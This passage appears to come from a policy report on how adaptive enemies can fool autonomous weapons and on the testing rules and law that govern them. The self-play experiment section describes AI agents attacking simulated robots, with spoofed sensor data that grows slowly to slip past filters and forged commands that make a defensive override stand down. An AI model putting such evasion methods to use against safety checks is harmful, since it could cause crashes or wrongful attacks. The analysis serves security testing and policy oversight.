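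The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not require the lowest possible level, and it gives no figure. Accepting some risk is reasonable in principle, since armies do so with every weapon, but the risk of this kind of weapon depends on how often it meets interference. Suppose the drone makes a wrong attack on 2 flights in 1,000 without deception and on 50 in 1,000 with it. If the enemy uses deception on a tenth of flights, the average is about 7 wrong attacks per 1,000 flights, and if the enemy uses it on half of them, the average is 26. Officials can decide what rate is acceptable, but the actual rate depends largely on the enemy.

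### Whether tests can show what the rules require

Ordinary testing can show whether wrong attacks caused by ordinary faults are rare. If a drone makes 300 test flights without a wrong attack, its testers can be fairly sure that it would make one on fewer than 1 per cent of flights, because a drone with a 1 per cent rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a result. To show a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 flights without a wrong attack.

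This reasoning assumes that the test flights resemble the flights in war, and an enemy will try to make them different. Suppose that one roof pattern in 500 would make the drone attack a bus. Testers who try 100 patterns at random have an 82 per cent chance of finding no problem. An enemy with a captured drone can try patterns on a workbench until one works, which would take about 500 attempts on average, and then paint it on every bus in the district. Even an accurate estimate of one in 500 would then be almost useless for predicting how often the drone would attack buses there.

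Testers can search a weapon for weaknesses as an enemy would. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. Two testers got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

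The GAO's findings are old and not specific to autonomous weapons, but they are still instructive because the tests found weaknesses that programmes often failed to address. One programme had fixed only 1 of 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment, and some officials dismissed test results as unrealistic. A GAO follow-up in 2021 found more testing and better access to experts, but three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon signed them.

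### When attack and defence adapt to each other

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to the directive's "adaptive adversaries". AI coding agents wrote programs to attack and defend a simulated humanoid robot, which had to walk three metres across a flat floor. Each of the eight rounds had five attack programs and one defence program. Between rounds, the agents studied their opponents' code and the results, then had up to an hour to write better programs.

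The attackers could already send messages inside the robot's software, so they could fake its sensor readings or issue commands. The defender could check and filter the data that the walking software received.

| Type of run | Runs | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, with or without the defence | 16 | 16 |
| Attack without the defence | 40 | 10 |
| Attack with the defence | 120 | 25 |

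The defended robot did slightly worse under attack than the undefended one, reaching the goal in 21 per cent of runs instead of 25 per cent. The defence helped against the 30 attacks that had stopped the undefended robot, letting the robot reach the goal in 11 of 90 runs. But it made things worse against the other ten attacks, which had all failed against the undefended robot. With the defence on, the robot reached the goal in only 14 of 30 runs against them.

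Each of those ten attacks ran only once without the defence, so some may have been dangerous but failed by chance. The defence may also have caused some of the failures when an attack triggered it.

Benaharon and colleagues tested attacks and defenses on a simulated car. In the third round, the defender added a program that took over the driving when the normal software came under attack, and the car reached its goal in all five matches. The program was designed to stand down if it detected driving commands from another source. In the next round, an attacker sent such commands to make it stand down, and it did, and the car crashed. A jammer can trigger a weapon's default action in much the same way.

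Slow deception was also a problem for the humanoid's defender. Attackers made the robot fall by feeding it a false tilt that grew gradually, so the early readings were small enough to pass the filter. After the defender lowered the largest tilt it would accept from about 20 degrees to about 13, the robot reached the goal in two runs out of three. A later attack falsified a different input, the robot's progress towards the goal, slowly enough to stay under the defender's speed limit. The satellite spoofers described earlier used the same method against ships and drones.

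This is good evidence that a defence can pass today's tests and fail soon after an opponent has studied it, but weak evidence about how often a real weapon would fail. Each kind of machine had only one eight-round contest, in simulation, and the defender had about an hour per round, while a weapons maker might have years. The robot also did not choose targets, so a failed run meant that it fell over or missed its goal, not that it attacked the wrong thing.

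It matters even more that the attackers already had access that a well-built weapon should deny them. In the HACMS experiments, professional attackers found no way into a quadcopter that provably rejected forged messages. The two results are compatible because such a proof rules out a whole class of attacks, while an attacker can get past a filter for implausible data by making the forged data plausible enough. Designers can rely on proofs for commands and keys, but for sensors and target recognition they have little choice except to keep testing for as long as the weapon is in service.

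### The directive under revision

It is now unclear how often the Pentagon will retest weapons. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

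According to the Congressional Research Service, a law from late 2023 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain its reasons. The Pentagon had dropped the sentence about lost communications less than a year earlier, so the law did not require it to explain that change.

The memorandum tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to carry out rigorous security testing. It calls for contracts or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A yearly review of the directive could improve security, because enemy countermeasures change faster than the directive has. But the first revision could also be used to weaken the tests.

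Senator Ruben Gallego raised that concern a week later in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the Pentagon was balancing speed against enemy manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm" (Gallego, 2026). He added that if an American weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an enemy could gain more from causing such an incident than from destroying the weapon. The stray drones in Latvia helped to bring down a government even though they did far less harm than that.

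Outsiders have little evidence about how well the existing reviews work. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through them.

A bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would put the requirements into law. It repeats the duty to test against adaptive adversaries and makes each approval valid for three years, which is better than no expiry date. But an opponent may find a new trick in days, so the bill's separate requirement to monitor weapons and retest them when conditions change would matter more in a war.

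The Senate Armed Services Committee included most of this language in its annual defence bill on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee's version would also require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection, and would set up a central record of failures and near misses. Both would help investigators, and the central record could reveal a shared flaw before it caused a disaster. The bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for the tests, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds, according to the same article. In the summer of 2026 it was uncertain whether the full Congress would pass these provisions.

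The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that the software which combines sensor data and selects targets is part of the weapon. This argument is strong on security grounds. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so an enemy might achieve more by deceiving a planning program exempt from its tests than by attacking a drone that had passed them.

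### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous weapons and drones. According to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, the command is meant to deal with a buying system that cannot keep up with technology. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each armed service will also set up its own component command.

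The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet operate. According to a plan that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, the Pentagon will choose a commander by 7 January 2027 and the command will begin work by 1 October. Its approved mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement doesn't mention testing or security, and nothing in the published plans changes the directive.

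The command could still affect who carries out the directive's duties. The Department of Defense directive assigns the design and testing of weapons to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies. The duties of other combatant commands mainly concern how the weapons are used. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", which would let it do work that the directive assigns to the services. The general testing rules would still apply to its weapons, but a revised directive should state who is responsible for meeting them.

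Congress may go further. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the defence bill would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, apparently the same idea under another name. PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, reports that the commander would be the main operational test authority for such systems.

Testers who work alongside the drone crews would hear about a new decoy quickly and could retest within days. But the commander under orders to field weapons fast would also judge whether they were ready. The GAO describes officials who dismissed bad results as unrealistic, which is a good reason to leave the final judgement with someone outside the command.

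### The talks in Geneva

International rules on interference are much more limited. In 2019 the UN expert group on autonomous weapons affirmed a set of guiding principles, one of which is that states developing or acquiring such weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and data spoofing, and the risk that terrorists will obtain the weapons. The principle is not binding, and a state could satisfy it by considering these risks without acting on them.

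The principle also omits jamming. A state could protect a drone perfectly against hacking and spoofing, program it to attack whenever it lost its communications link, and still comply with the principle. The group's later draft goes a little further by requiring a means of deactivation, but a timer alone could meet that requirement.

The draft's future depended on the treaty's review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument. The 128 member states put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished. They decide by consensus, so a few governments were able to block a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

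The United States prefers voluntary norms and already promotes a political declaration on military AI, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Russia argues that existing law already governs these weapons and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests. By contrast, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol. Most participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

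The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were at least open to negotiating one. It called the conference's outcome a diluted mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross also regretted the result and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward".

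As Russia argues, existing law covers more than campaigners sometimes suggest. Attackers must already take feasible precautions, and an army that ignores known spoofing may be failing to do so. But the general rules do not specify what a weapon must do when its link fails, how long a test result remains valid, or who must warn a neighbour about a stray drone. A new instrument, binding or not, could settle these points, though a binding one would be harder to abandon during a war.

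A binding duty to secure weapons would be hard to enforce. A government would have to reveal the limits of its checks to prove that a drone resists spoofing. It could also change the software the day after an inspection. Duties with visible results would be easier to check. For example, if a state promised to warn its neighbours whenever it lost control of an armed drone, the neighbours could compare the time of the warning with the time of the crash.
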